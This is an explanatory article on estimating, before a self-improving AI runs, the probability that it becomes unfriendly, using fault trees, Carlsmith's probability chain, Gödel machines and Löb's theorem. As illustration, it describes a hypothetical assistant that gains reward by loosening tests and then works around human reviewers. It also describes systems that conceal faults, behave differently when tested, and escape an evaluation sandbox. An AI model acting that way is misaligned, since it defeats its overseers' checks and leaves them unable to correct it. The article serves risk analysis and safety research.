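# Estimating the risk that a self-improving AI design is unfriendly before it is run

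## What is being estimated, and why before the system runs

A seed AI is an AI system designed to improve its own design, then the improved design, and so on. Such a system is unfriendly if its goals or behaviour seriously diverge from human interests, whether or not anyone intended that. Estimating the risk means finding the probability of that outcome, or at least an upper limit on it, while people can still decide not to run the system.

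Suppose a company builds a programming assistant and sets it to improve its own ability to repair faulty software. The assistant can rewrite the code it runs on, adjust its own parameters (the numbers inside a model that training sets) and train a successor. Each of these changes is a self-modification. The company's specification, its statement of what the system should do and avoid, requires the assistant to repair faults and leave the tests alone. Early rounds go well. In the fifth round, the assistant trains a successor with a heavier reward for passing tests, and the successor learns that it can pass a test by quietly loosening it. The damage so far is a handful of bad repairs. By the thirtieth round, a descendant with the same tendency runs the company's servers. It loses reward when human reviewers reject its work, just as it once did when tests failed, so it starts to work around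 the reviewers. The risk estimate is the probability, judged before the first round, that running this design in this way will lead to an outcome of that kind.

For most software, the risk estimate could wait until after release, because engineers can patch the faults users report and the program has no means of stopping them. A system that has become more capable than its overseers may not be correctable in this way, since it might conceal a fault or block a repair that would interfere with its goals. A real chance that the first serious mistake allows no second attempt is enough to make an estimate after the system runs worth very little. Self-improvement adds a further difficulty, because a faulty version helps to build its replacement.

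### The early dispute

The vocabulary comes largely from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines Friendly AI by conduct, as actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, taken by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky left open exactly which behaviours qualify, remarking that twenty futurists would give twenty answers, but some cases are easy. In a stock example used by sceptics, an AI sets out to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and converts the whole solar system into computing hardware on the way. Yudkowsky pointed out that everyone who hears the story recognises the behaviour as unfriendly, so people already have the judgement that the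 machine lacks, and the difficulty is getting it into the machine.

Two of Yudkowsky's design rules explain why he wanted the work done first. One is that a solution may not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would then fail as the AI improved. The other is to assume, as a precaution, that people will be unable to constrain the AI by force. His chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008) argues that if a system's intelligence can jump, its programmers cannot count on being able to monitor it, rewrite it against its will, or keep control of its reward signal. They therefore have to understand friendliness before they switch the system on.

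Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wrote a line of praise for the front of the 2001 book, but by 2010 he was the best-known critic of its conclusion from within the same small field. In a blog post, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea", he attacked the claim that anyone who built advanced AI without a worked-out theory of friendliness would very probably bring about the end of humanity. He accepted that the risk was real but saw no argument for so high a probability, and he doubted that theorists could produce a good account of AI ethics by reasoning alone. He thought such a theory would come only from building early systems, studying how they behave, and generalising from the observations, as other sciences do.

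Part of the disagreement was about which systems the probability should cover. Goertzel recalled a colleague of Yudkowsky's telling him that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would have practically no chance of being friendly. He answered that nobody proposes to build a random mind, and that he had in mind a system with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, which people would raise with care and bring into society. Kaj Sotala quoted the exchange in a draft, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, and conceded the point. The relevant systems for such an estimate are still those that a given design and training process could produce. A commenter on the draft added that most random programs crash or loop, so random programs are weak evidence about the few that can improve themselves.

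Sotala then restated the argument without relying on random minds. A learning system forms its own concepts of things such as happiness or harm. Human behaviour is consistent with many slightly different versions of those concepts, and a capable system that pursues the wrong version may produce a terrible outcome. The concepts are also hard to identify from outside, so people could not reliably tell a friendly system from one that merely seems friendly, and they would have no safe way to test which they had. Another commenter asked why a superior intelligence would fail to grasp what its makers had meant. Sotala replied that a system's programming is what motivates it, so the system does not interpret it as a servant interprets an order. Understanding what its makers meant would not by itself change its motives, just as a person who learns why evolution produced hunger still gets hungry.

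That reply shows that understanding alone would not be enough, but it doesn't help estimate the size of the risk. Sotala's "very large chance" of unfriendliness depends on several premises, and he gave no numbers for any of them. One reader with a background in theoretical computer science complained that the draft never defined the kind of system it was about, which makes the premises hard to check.

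The two camps also disagreed about whether early systems would provide evidence about later ones. Goertzel's programme depends on this, while Yudkowsky's side doubted that lessons from weaker systems would carry over. Companies have since followed Goertzel's approach in building the systems without waiting for the theory. Whether the theory arrives in time depends on how fast it develops compared with the systems.

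### Three meanings of "before it is run"

In the early literature, programmers would write a goal system that a colleague could read before anyone started the machine. Developers now train their leading systems by choosing an architecture, data and an objective, then letting an automatic process adjust the parameters until the model scores well. No line in the resulting model states its goals. "Before it is run" can therefore refer to three moments, and the evidence available differs at each.

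Before a training run, the system does not exist, but reviewers can examine the training code, data, objective, specification and planned amount of computing power. They can also study smaller or earlier models trained in similar ways. They cannot tell from this evidence which goals the trained system will have, so an estimate at this stage covers all the systems that the training run might produce. Stopping is also easiest before the run begins.

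Before a model is put to internal use, its parameters already exist, so staff can question it, give it tasks in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and examine the activity inside its network. But these tests already involve running the model. It may be able to recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, which weakens any inference from good conduct in the sandbox to good conduct outside. Tests can also do harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cyber-security evaluation, supposedly in isolation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, published an investigation of the episode that August.

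Checking for this risk at public release is too late, because a company's own researchers use a new model first, often to work on the next one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models behind the recent gains at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Before a proposed self-modification takes effect, reviewers have a much narrower question. They know the old version's record, have the new version or the code that would produce it, and can list every difference between the two. A gate, meaning a procedure that accepts or rejects such a change in advance, might run both versions on the same tasks or require a proof that some property survives the change. If the change is a few lines of code, a person can read it. If it replaces all the parameters of a large model, the full list of differences is nearly useless to a human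 reader, so the reviewers have to test behaviour instead. They also have to remember that the system that proposed the change may have written the tests or the summary recommending it.

With trained systems, these moments merge. Once a company uses a model for research, the model writes code and prepares data for its successor, so a check before internal use is also the last check before the model can influence the next training run. The time available for this check is shrinking. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training its three unreleased models in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that each faster cycle leaves less time to verify a model before it helps to build the next one.

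### How far self-improvement has come

No publicly known system is a seed AI in the full sense. In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that several leading companies now credit AI with most of their new code, but find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

The most detailed outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It is based on eleven weeks of unusual access to the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the public version. METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published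 measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. On that index, the growth rate since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary that treats METR's finding as cause for alarm, quotes the conclusions at length.

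The figure depends on how the analysis is done. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the treatment of the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays two more of METR's cautions: the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make progress in other periods look faster by comparison.

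METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power spent on training, did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and the contributions simply add together, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI helps mainly by assisting human researchers. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the finding on autonomy by saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

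In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backwards from the result to estimate how much assistance it would take to double the pace. She is on METR's staff but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report.

1. Capability growth comes from two sources, more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose that each used to supply half. If compute keeps its old pace while the total goes from 1 to 2, the algorithmic part has to go from 0.5 to 1.5, a threefold increase. Had algorithms supplied two thirds of the growth, the increase would be 2.5-fold. Cotra allows for 2 to 3.
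2. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments do not speed up, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To hold the new pace after several months, the boost to labour has to be larger still, perhaps 10 times.

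In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because METR regards those polls as very weak evidence and the second step assumes equal weights for convenience. If labour counted for more than half, a smaller boost would be enough.

Others think that people are reading far too much into the result. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter written by an OpenAI employee, distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is an input to making more and better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which it plans and carries out the development of its successor autonomously. Railways were weakly recursive because they carried the materials for more railways, and people did not fear them for that. The newsletter finds ample evidence of weak recursion at the AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. Doubling progress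 on well-specified tasks still requires someone to specify them, and the writer suspects that this is mostly done by human researchers following the aims of human managers. He adds that training accounts for only part of the compute companies use, because they have also enormously increased the amount they use to run models, including for research.

He is right that METR's finding does not show a seed AI at work. But the distinction is less reassuring about risk, because a model can pass on a flaw without ever choosing a research agenda. In the invented company above, the trouble began with a flaw that passed from one version to the next. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone who compromised a research agent inside a laboratory could subtly influence the systems the laboratory builds afterwards.

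Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which Cotra summarises in two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must be plausibly attributable to AI. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning line. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones.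 A day earlier, in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had judged that model to be below the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Anthropic has thus made a formal judgement about how fast systems it has yet to finish will arrive, but not about whether they will be friendly.

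## Stating the risk and dividing it into parts

The question "Is this design unfriendly?" is too vague to have a probability, because two people could agree on everything a system will do and still disagree about whether that makes it unfriendly, or about how long it must behave well to count as friendly. Before estimating anything, assessors need to write down the event whose probability they want, the period it covers, the conditions under which the system will run, and the level of risk they would tolerate.

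People estimating the risk also need to state it as a number. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a form for reviewers of a long report on AI risk, explains that even rough probabilities are preferable to words such as "plausible" and "unlikely". One reader may take "unlikely" to mean one chance in five, while another takes it to mean one in a thousand.

### Turning the question into a forecast

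Published definitions of the event differ widely. California's SB 53, as summarised by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, concerns risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power away from nearly all of humanity. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, left "major global catastrophe" undefined but assumed that humanity's loss of control would not be a catastrophe in itself. A future in which machines rule and people live comfortably could therefore count as the event for Carlsmith but not for Barrett and Baum.

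All of these events are harms, whereas unfriendliness is a possible cause of harm. A system can have bad goals and never get the chance to act on them, because its containment holds or someone switches it off. When deciding about a design, it helps to estimate unfriendliness separately from containment. However, nobody can observe a goal directly. Assessors can add a behavioural stand-in, such as "a version in use deliberately defeats a check that the company has placed on it", but a system that hides its goals would pass.

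The period covered by the estimate could end at a calendar date, such as the 2070 that Carlsmith used. Aviation regulators instead count flight hours. For a seed AI, the number of accepted self-modifications is often a better unit than calendar time, since a fast system may go through as many in a week as a slow one does in a year.

The conditions of use include the tools, permissions and software around the model, which is why Jackson and colleagues assess whole AI systems and not bare models. Assessors can also leave a risk out of the estimate by defining the conditions too narrowly. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn that this can happen in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. People who want an argument they can finish may choose a narrower setting than the one the system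 will meet. The programming assistant in the earlier example began by repairing faulty software and ended up running the company's servers. An estimate that covered only the repairs would have missed the more important risk, which came from running the servers.

The tolerable level of risk should be set before the risk is estimated, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines risk tolerance as a level of risk that an organisation, a regulator or society deems acceptable in advance. Some aviation requirements demand a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. No comparable figure exists for seed AI, so suppose the invented company chooses 1 in 1,000 for the whole run. It then needs to estimate the probability that, if the assistant runs with access to the company's code and servers, the version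 in use will have goals that seriously diverge from human interests by the 1,000th accepted change, and check whether that probability is below 1 in 1,000.

### Working back from the outcome

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a bad outcome, the top event, and traces it back to its possible causes. The levels are connected by logic gates. An AND gate means that the event above it happens only if all the events below it happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If the causes are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate, and at an OR gate multiplies the probabilities that each cause does *not* occur and subtracts the result from 1. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees. Its analysts broke nuclear accidents down into smaller failures whose probabilities they could estimate. An event tree runs in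 the other direction, from one initial failure forward to its possible consequences.

Barrett and Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, built a fault tree specifically for seed AI. Their top event is a global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Six conditions must all hold for it to occur:

- **The AI gains the power to dominate the world.**
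  - Self-improvement can in fact lead to superintelligence.
  - Someone creates a seed AI.
  - Containment fails.
- **The AI uses that power unsafely.**
  - Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
  - The AI does not make its own goals safe.
  - Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

A company deciding whether to run a particular design can set aside several of these conditions. The creation of a seed AI is the decision under review, so its probability is 1. Containment and deterrence affect whether an unfriendly system does harm, but do not make it friendly. That leaves the two conditions about goals. Some writers argue that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative on its own. Others answer that a capable system could pursue almost any simple goal as destructively as the AI in the Riemann Hypothesis example.

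Barrett and Baum give the most detailed breakdown of human attempts to make the AI friendly. They separate attempts that use mathematical proof before launch, attempts to steer the AI by reward and punishment as it grows, and all other attempts. Each can fail because nobody tries it, because the theory is wrong, because the implementation is faulty, because an adversary interferes, or for some other reason, and each failure can come before or during self-improvement. That makes 30 points of failure. They assign no probabilities to these because they consider many of the values highly uncertain.

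Barrett and Baum were also unsure about some of the gates. A second version of this branch lists four kinds of safety measure that designers could build in before launch: safe goals, goal stability (goals stay the same through self-modification), openness to correction, and a catch-all for other measures. If a system stays open to correction, it may not need stable goals, because people can repair them. One working measure might then keep the system safe, so all four would have to fail, which is an AND gate. But safe goals may be useless without stability, and then a single failure could make the system unsafe, which is an OR gate. They drew the gate as "AND/OR?".

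The choice of gate can greatly change the estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four measures fails independently with probability 0.2. The branch then fails with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, under the AND gate, and 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59, under the OR gate. The second figure is more than 350 times the first. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each arrangement of gates. Weighting the two gates equally here gives about 0.30, which mostly reflects ignorance about which gate is correct.

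A nuclear analyst can fill in the bottom of the tree with measured failure rates for pumps and valves. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that this doesn't carry over to AI because engineers cannot easily break a neural network into smaller parts with known failure rates, and the network may fail in ways the tree omits. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation, which is nearly a literal description of a seed AI. Under their framework, assessors still search for pathways, but they place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the assumptions behind each choice.

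### Multiplying down a chain

Carlsmith instead gave single numbers based on his own judgement. His argument is a chain of conditional probabilities. The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B *given A*, and the rule extends to any number of steps. He considered AI systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives, understand what gaining power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.

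| Step, assuming all the steps above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---:|---:|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
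| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The result was about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The two steps at 0.40 lower the overall estimate the most. One concerns the difficulty of building safe versions. He expected a *fully* safe system to be very hard to make, but thought that training against observable power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems unless a system deceived its testers. The other concerns the growth of the damage. He noted that $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of the disempowerment of all humanity. He still thought that the situation would be dire by that point, and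 that an adequate response was possible but far from certain.

The 5% figure is not the risk of a particular design, because the first two steps concern whether anyone builds these systems at all. If those steps hold, the remaining four multiply to about 0.10. That figure still covers all the systems the world might deploy, and one bad system among many could be enough. An assessor evaluating a single design needs a chain of steps about that design.

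### A worked example

The company's question has three parts, each conditional on the success of the one before it. The following numbers for these parts are illustrative and not based on any measurement.

1. The specification is wrong with probability 0.05. "Wrong" means that a system could follow it perfectly and still be unfriendly. The company's specification, for example, did not mention working around human reviewers.
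2. If the specification is right, the system fails to acquire it with probability 0.10. Training might, for instance, teach the assistant to make tests pass by any available means.
3. If the system acquires the right goals, it loses them at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per accepted change, over 1,000 changes.

The last part requires the arithmetic of repeated risk. The chance that the goals survive one change is 1 − 0.0001, or 0.9999. The chance that they survive 1,000 changes in a row is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, about 0.905. The chance of losing them somewhere along the way is therefore

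1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095.

Multiplying the rate by the number of changes gives nearly the same answer, here 0.1, as long as the total is small. For longer runs, this shortcut fails. At this rate, the probability that the system has lost its goals is 0.5 after about 6,930 changes and 0.63 after 10,000, where multiplying would give 1.

The design ends up friendly only if all three parts go well, so the probability of unfriendliness is

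1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.905) ≈ 0.23.

Of that total, a wrong specification contributes 0.050, failed acquisition 0.095 and lost goals 0.081. The contribution from lost goals is below 0.095 because a system can only lose goals it had.

| Part made perfect | Remaining probability of unfriendliness |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.23 |
| Specification | 0.19 |
| Acquisition | 0.14 |
| Goal stability | 0.145 |

Perfect goal stability would thus lower the risk only to 0.145, which is 145 times the company's tolerable level, because a system that never changes its goals also keeps bad ones. The company would still need extremely good stability to reach its target. Even with a perfect specification and perfect acquisition, a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the whole run allows a loss rate of only about one in a million per change.

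The calculation also assumes that goals, once lost, stay lost, and that the rate is constant, although later versions will be more capable and may make larger changes. If people could notice and repair half of the failures in time, the total would fall to about 0.11. Whether they could is the same dispute about openness to correction that left Barrett and Baum unsure of their gate.

### How the method can mislead

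A tree contains only the causes that someone thought of. The worked example has no branch for an adversary who tampers with the system, although Barrett and Baum's tree does. Adding a branch with a 0.05 chance of causing unfriendliness by some other route would raise the total from 0.23 to about 0.26. Carlsmith acknowledged that his own argument also leaves out some causes. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or less capable systems might seek power. He described his figure as a lower bound and would have added perhaps one or two percentage points. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, reach a similar view of many current risk models. Lower bounds are useful for comparing precautions, but a company that wants to show its risk is below a limit needs an upper bound.

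Wisakanto and colleagues offer a systematic way to look for missing branches. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they imagine the highest level plausible for that system, hold the rest fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. This will find more branches, but it cannot establish that none remain. Assessors must later allow for argument error, the chance that the analysis itself is wrong.

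Risk estimates can also go wrong when causes occur together. Suppose that a human reviewer and an automatic test each miss a bad self-modification one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it one time in a hundred. But the system that proposed the change may have written both the test and the summary that the reviewer reads. If the test misses a bad change, the reviewer might then miss it six times in ten, which raises the joint failure rate to 6 in 100. Ignoring a shared cause like this makes the risk look too small under an AND gate and too large under an OR gate, where the analyst counts overlapping failures separately.

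Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, because AI capabilities tend to rise together. Modelling the connections takes a lot of work, since five quantities have 10 possible pairs and ten have 45. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists two tools for doing so. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it, and a copula is a mathematical function that describes how uncertain quantities vary together. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it is hard to use when each version of a system helps to make the next. Analysts can get around this by giving every round its own set of events, but they then have many more numbers to estimate.

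Adding steps to a chain tends to push the estimated risk too low, because few people like to assign a probability as high as 0.98 to anything uncertain. Five steps at 0.9 multiply to 0.59, and five at 0.8 to 0.33, even though each step sounded likely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith discussed the objection and added a related one, that people find it hard to imagine they have really learned that the earlier steps came true. Someone who pictures a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage should probably revise many other beliefs about that world before judging the next step.

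As a check, Carlsmith restated his argument in three steps, with probabilities of 0.65, 0.35 and 0.20, and again got about 5%. The check is weak because he deliberately made his numbers consistent across the versions, and he said it did little to remove the bias. He also pointed out that a short argument can hide conditions that must all hold. The worked example tends to have the opposite bias, because any one of the failures it lists is enough. An assessor who thought of ten ways to fail and gave each a cautious probability of 0.05 would arrive at about 0.40. To tell which way an estimate is biased, one therefore has to look at the gates as well as the number of steps.

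A single figure also implies false precision, and one based on middle values can understate the average risk. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the answer ran from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In the worked example, if the rate of goal loss is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per change, the total risk is 0.69, 0.23 or 0.15. The average of the three is about 0.36, well above the 0.23 from the middle rate, because the highest rate adds far more risk than the lowest removes.

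Analysts can show how uncertain a risk estimate is by giving each input a range of values, repeating the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges, and reporting the spread of results. The ranges still come from somebody's judgement, often an expert panel's, which a recent, heavily publicised failure can distort. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that when evidence is this thin, policymakers need not ask experts only for probabilities, because there are other tools for handling uncertainty.

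The usual reply to these objections is that people who refuse to write down a model still rely on one, and nobody else can inspect it. An explicit model at least shows where people disagree. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, found that differences in expert judgement could greatly change the estimated risk of catastrophe. They used the seed-AI tree to analyse a dispute between Goertzel and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. One disputed point, whether an AI might create desirable values for itself, has its own place in the tree. Carlsmith's chain made a similar exchange possible. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* accepts that the risk by 2070 is at least 5%, but calls that number much too low and tries to locate the disagreement.

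I find no answer in any of this to the problem of accuracy.

 

A model can show where people disagree and still give the wrong number. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can check these models against outcomes, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. They suggest that models with different totals can still be useful if they rank precautions in the same order. The worked example fails that test because its ranking depends on the loss rate. At a loss rate of 1 in 10,000 per change, perfect acquisition helps slightly more than perfect stability. At 1 in 1,000, perfect stability would cut the risk from 0.69 to 0.145, while perfect acquisition would only cut it to 0.65. Two reviewers who assumed these different rates would disagree about what to fix first, but they would know they needed to find out how often a single accepted change alters the system's goals.

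## Proving that a design keeps its goals when it rewrites itself

One way to stop a system from losing its goals is to let it rewrite itself only after it has proved that the rewrite serves them. If the proofs are correct and describe the real machine, later rewrites are as safe as the first. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) works out a design of this kind.

### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and may do so badly. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms, statements that it may assume without proof, which describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code and whatever the designers know about its surroundings. The axioms also contain a utility function, a formula that scores possible futures. In Schmidhuber's standard example, the score is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

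u = E[r(now) + … + r(end)].

Here r is the reward at each time step, and E is the probability-weighted average over possible futures. The machine accepts a rewrite by the following rule.

1. The search program pairs a candidate rewrite with an attempted proof.
2. It checks whether the proof establishes that making this rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
3. If so, the machine makes the rewrite. Otherwise, the search continues.

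In step 2, leaving the code as it is means that the search continues, so this option already includes any better rewrites the machine might find later. A rewrite passes only if making it now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber proves that every accepted rewrite is therefore the best available, given the axioms and the machine's limited resources. A rewrite can replace any part of the code, including the search program.

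The rule tends to preserve the machine's goal because the machine evaluates every rewrite with its current utility function. A successor that pursued something else would usually score worse by that function, so no proof in its favour would exist. But the rule does not test the function itself. Schmidhuber's later survey, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), describes the function as arbitrary and chosen by the user. Suppose the invented company's utility function counted the tests that the assistant's repairs pass. The machine could then prove that a successor that loosens tests would score higher, and would adopt it. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain input reads "11", whatever the cause, so a rewrite that gave the machine control of that input could also pass.

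Because a Gödel machine insists on proof, it must ignore some real improvements. Some cannot be proved useful, since Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Others have proofs that are too long for the machine to find. Schmidhuber was not troubled by this, because he thought humans could not do much with an improvement that nobody can prove useful either. A bigger difficulty arises when the rewritten machine will also make decisions by proof.

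### Approving a successor without predicting it

The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, did not know which moves it would make. As the article *Vingean reflection* explains, they were still justified in believing that it was trying to win, because they knew how it searched for moves. Vingean reflection is reasoning of this kind about a system whose exact outputs the reasoner cannot predict, especially a system similar to the reasoner.

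Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that a seed AI has to reason about its successors abstractly. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), this is because a system that could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle. They studied agents that rely on formal proofs because they thought proof was the best available model of such abstract reasoning, but they did not expect real systems to act on proofs alone.

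*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) had already identified the main obstacle. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Let T be a formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof), and let G be the agent's goal. A parent agent takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the parent would reason as follows.

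1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action leads to G.
2. So, whatever action the successor takes, T proves that this action leads to G.
3. Therefore the action does lead to G.

The first two steps follow from the successor's code. For the third, the parent must also prove that whatever T proves is true. It must prove this for every action the successor might take, because it does not know which one the successor will choose. Logicians write □φ for "T proves φ", where φ is any statement. In this notation, the parent needs □φ → φ, which means that if T proves φ, then φ is true.

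### Löb's theorem

That seems a small thing to ask, since anyone who uses T presumably believes its theorems. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove □φ → φ only when it can already prove φ. With T ⊢ φ as the notation for the fact that T proves φ, the theorem is:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

The theorem holds for any T that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. If such a T proves a statement, it can also prove that it does so, and it can prove this general fact about itself. To derive the theorem, assume that T ⊢ (□φ → φ).

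1. Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences gives a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves ψ, then φ". In symbols, T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
2. Now reason inside T, and suppose that ψ is provable. By step 1, □ψ → φ is provable too. If ψ is provable, then □ψ is also provable. Putting these together makes φ provable. So T ⊢ (□ψ → □φ).
3. The assumption leads from □φ to φ, so T ⊢ (□ψ → φ).
4. By step 1, this is equivalent to ψ, so T ⊢ ψ.
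5. Since T proves ψ, it can prove that it does, so T ⊢ □ψ.
6. Steps 3 and 5 together give T ⊢ φ.

If T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove the false statement 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore cannot prove that all its theorems are true. This result includes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

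The parent can still prove □φ → φ when it has already proved φ, so in practice it would have to verify each of the successor's possible actions itself, which the Vingean principle rules out. By this standard, the parent could not even approve an exact copy of itself on another computer.

The assistant could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. A parent that uses T₁ can then approve a successor that uses T₀. To approve two generations in a row, it would need T₂, which adds the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on. If each of the company's 1,000 changes produced a new version that acts on proofs, the original assistant would have to start with T₁₀₀₀. Each version could prove less than the one before, even as it became more capable in other ways. After the last change, the assistant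 would be left with T₀ and could not approve another version of this kind.

### Ways round the obstacle

Carelessly giving every version the same strength leads to a different problem. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found that naive approaches in one logical model either block obviously safe rewrites or let an agent put off an important task forever. They call the second failure the procrastination paradox. Suppose the assistant has to install a security repair but can choose the day. Today's version reasons that it can leave the job to tomorrow's version, which it trusts to make sure the repair happens. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and no version ever installs the repair.

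Fallenstein and Soares proposed model polymorphism. *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) describes it as requiring a proof that an action is safe for some number of further steps, while keeping the number hidden from the proof system. The aim is to let successors use the same form of argument while avoiding the procrastination paradox.

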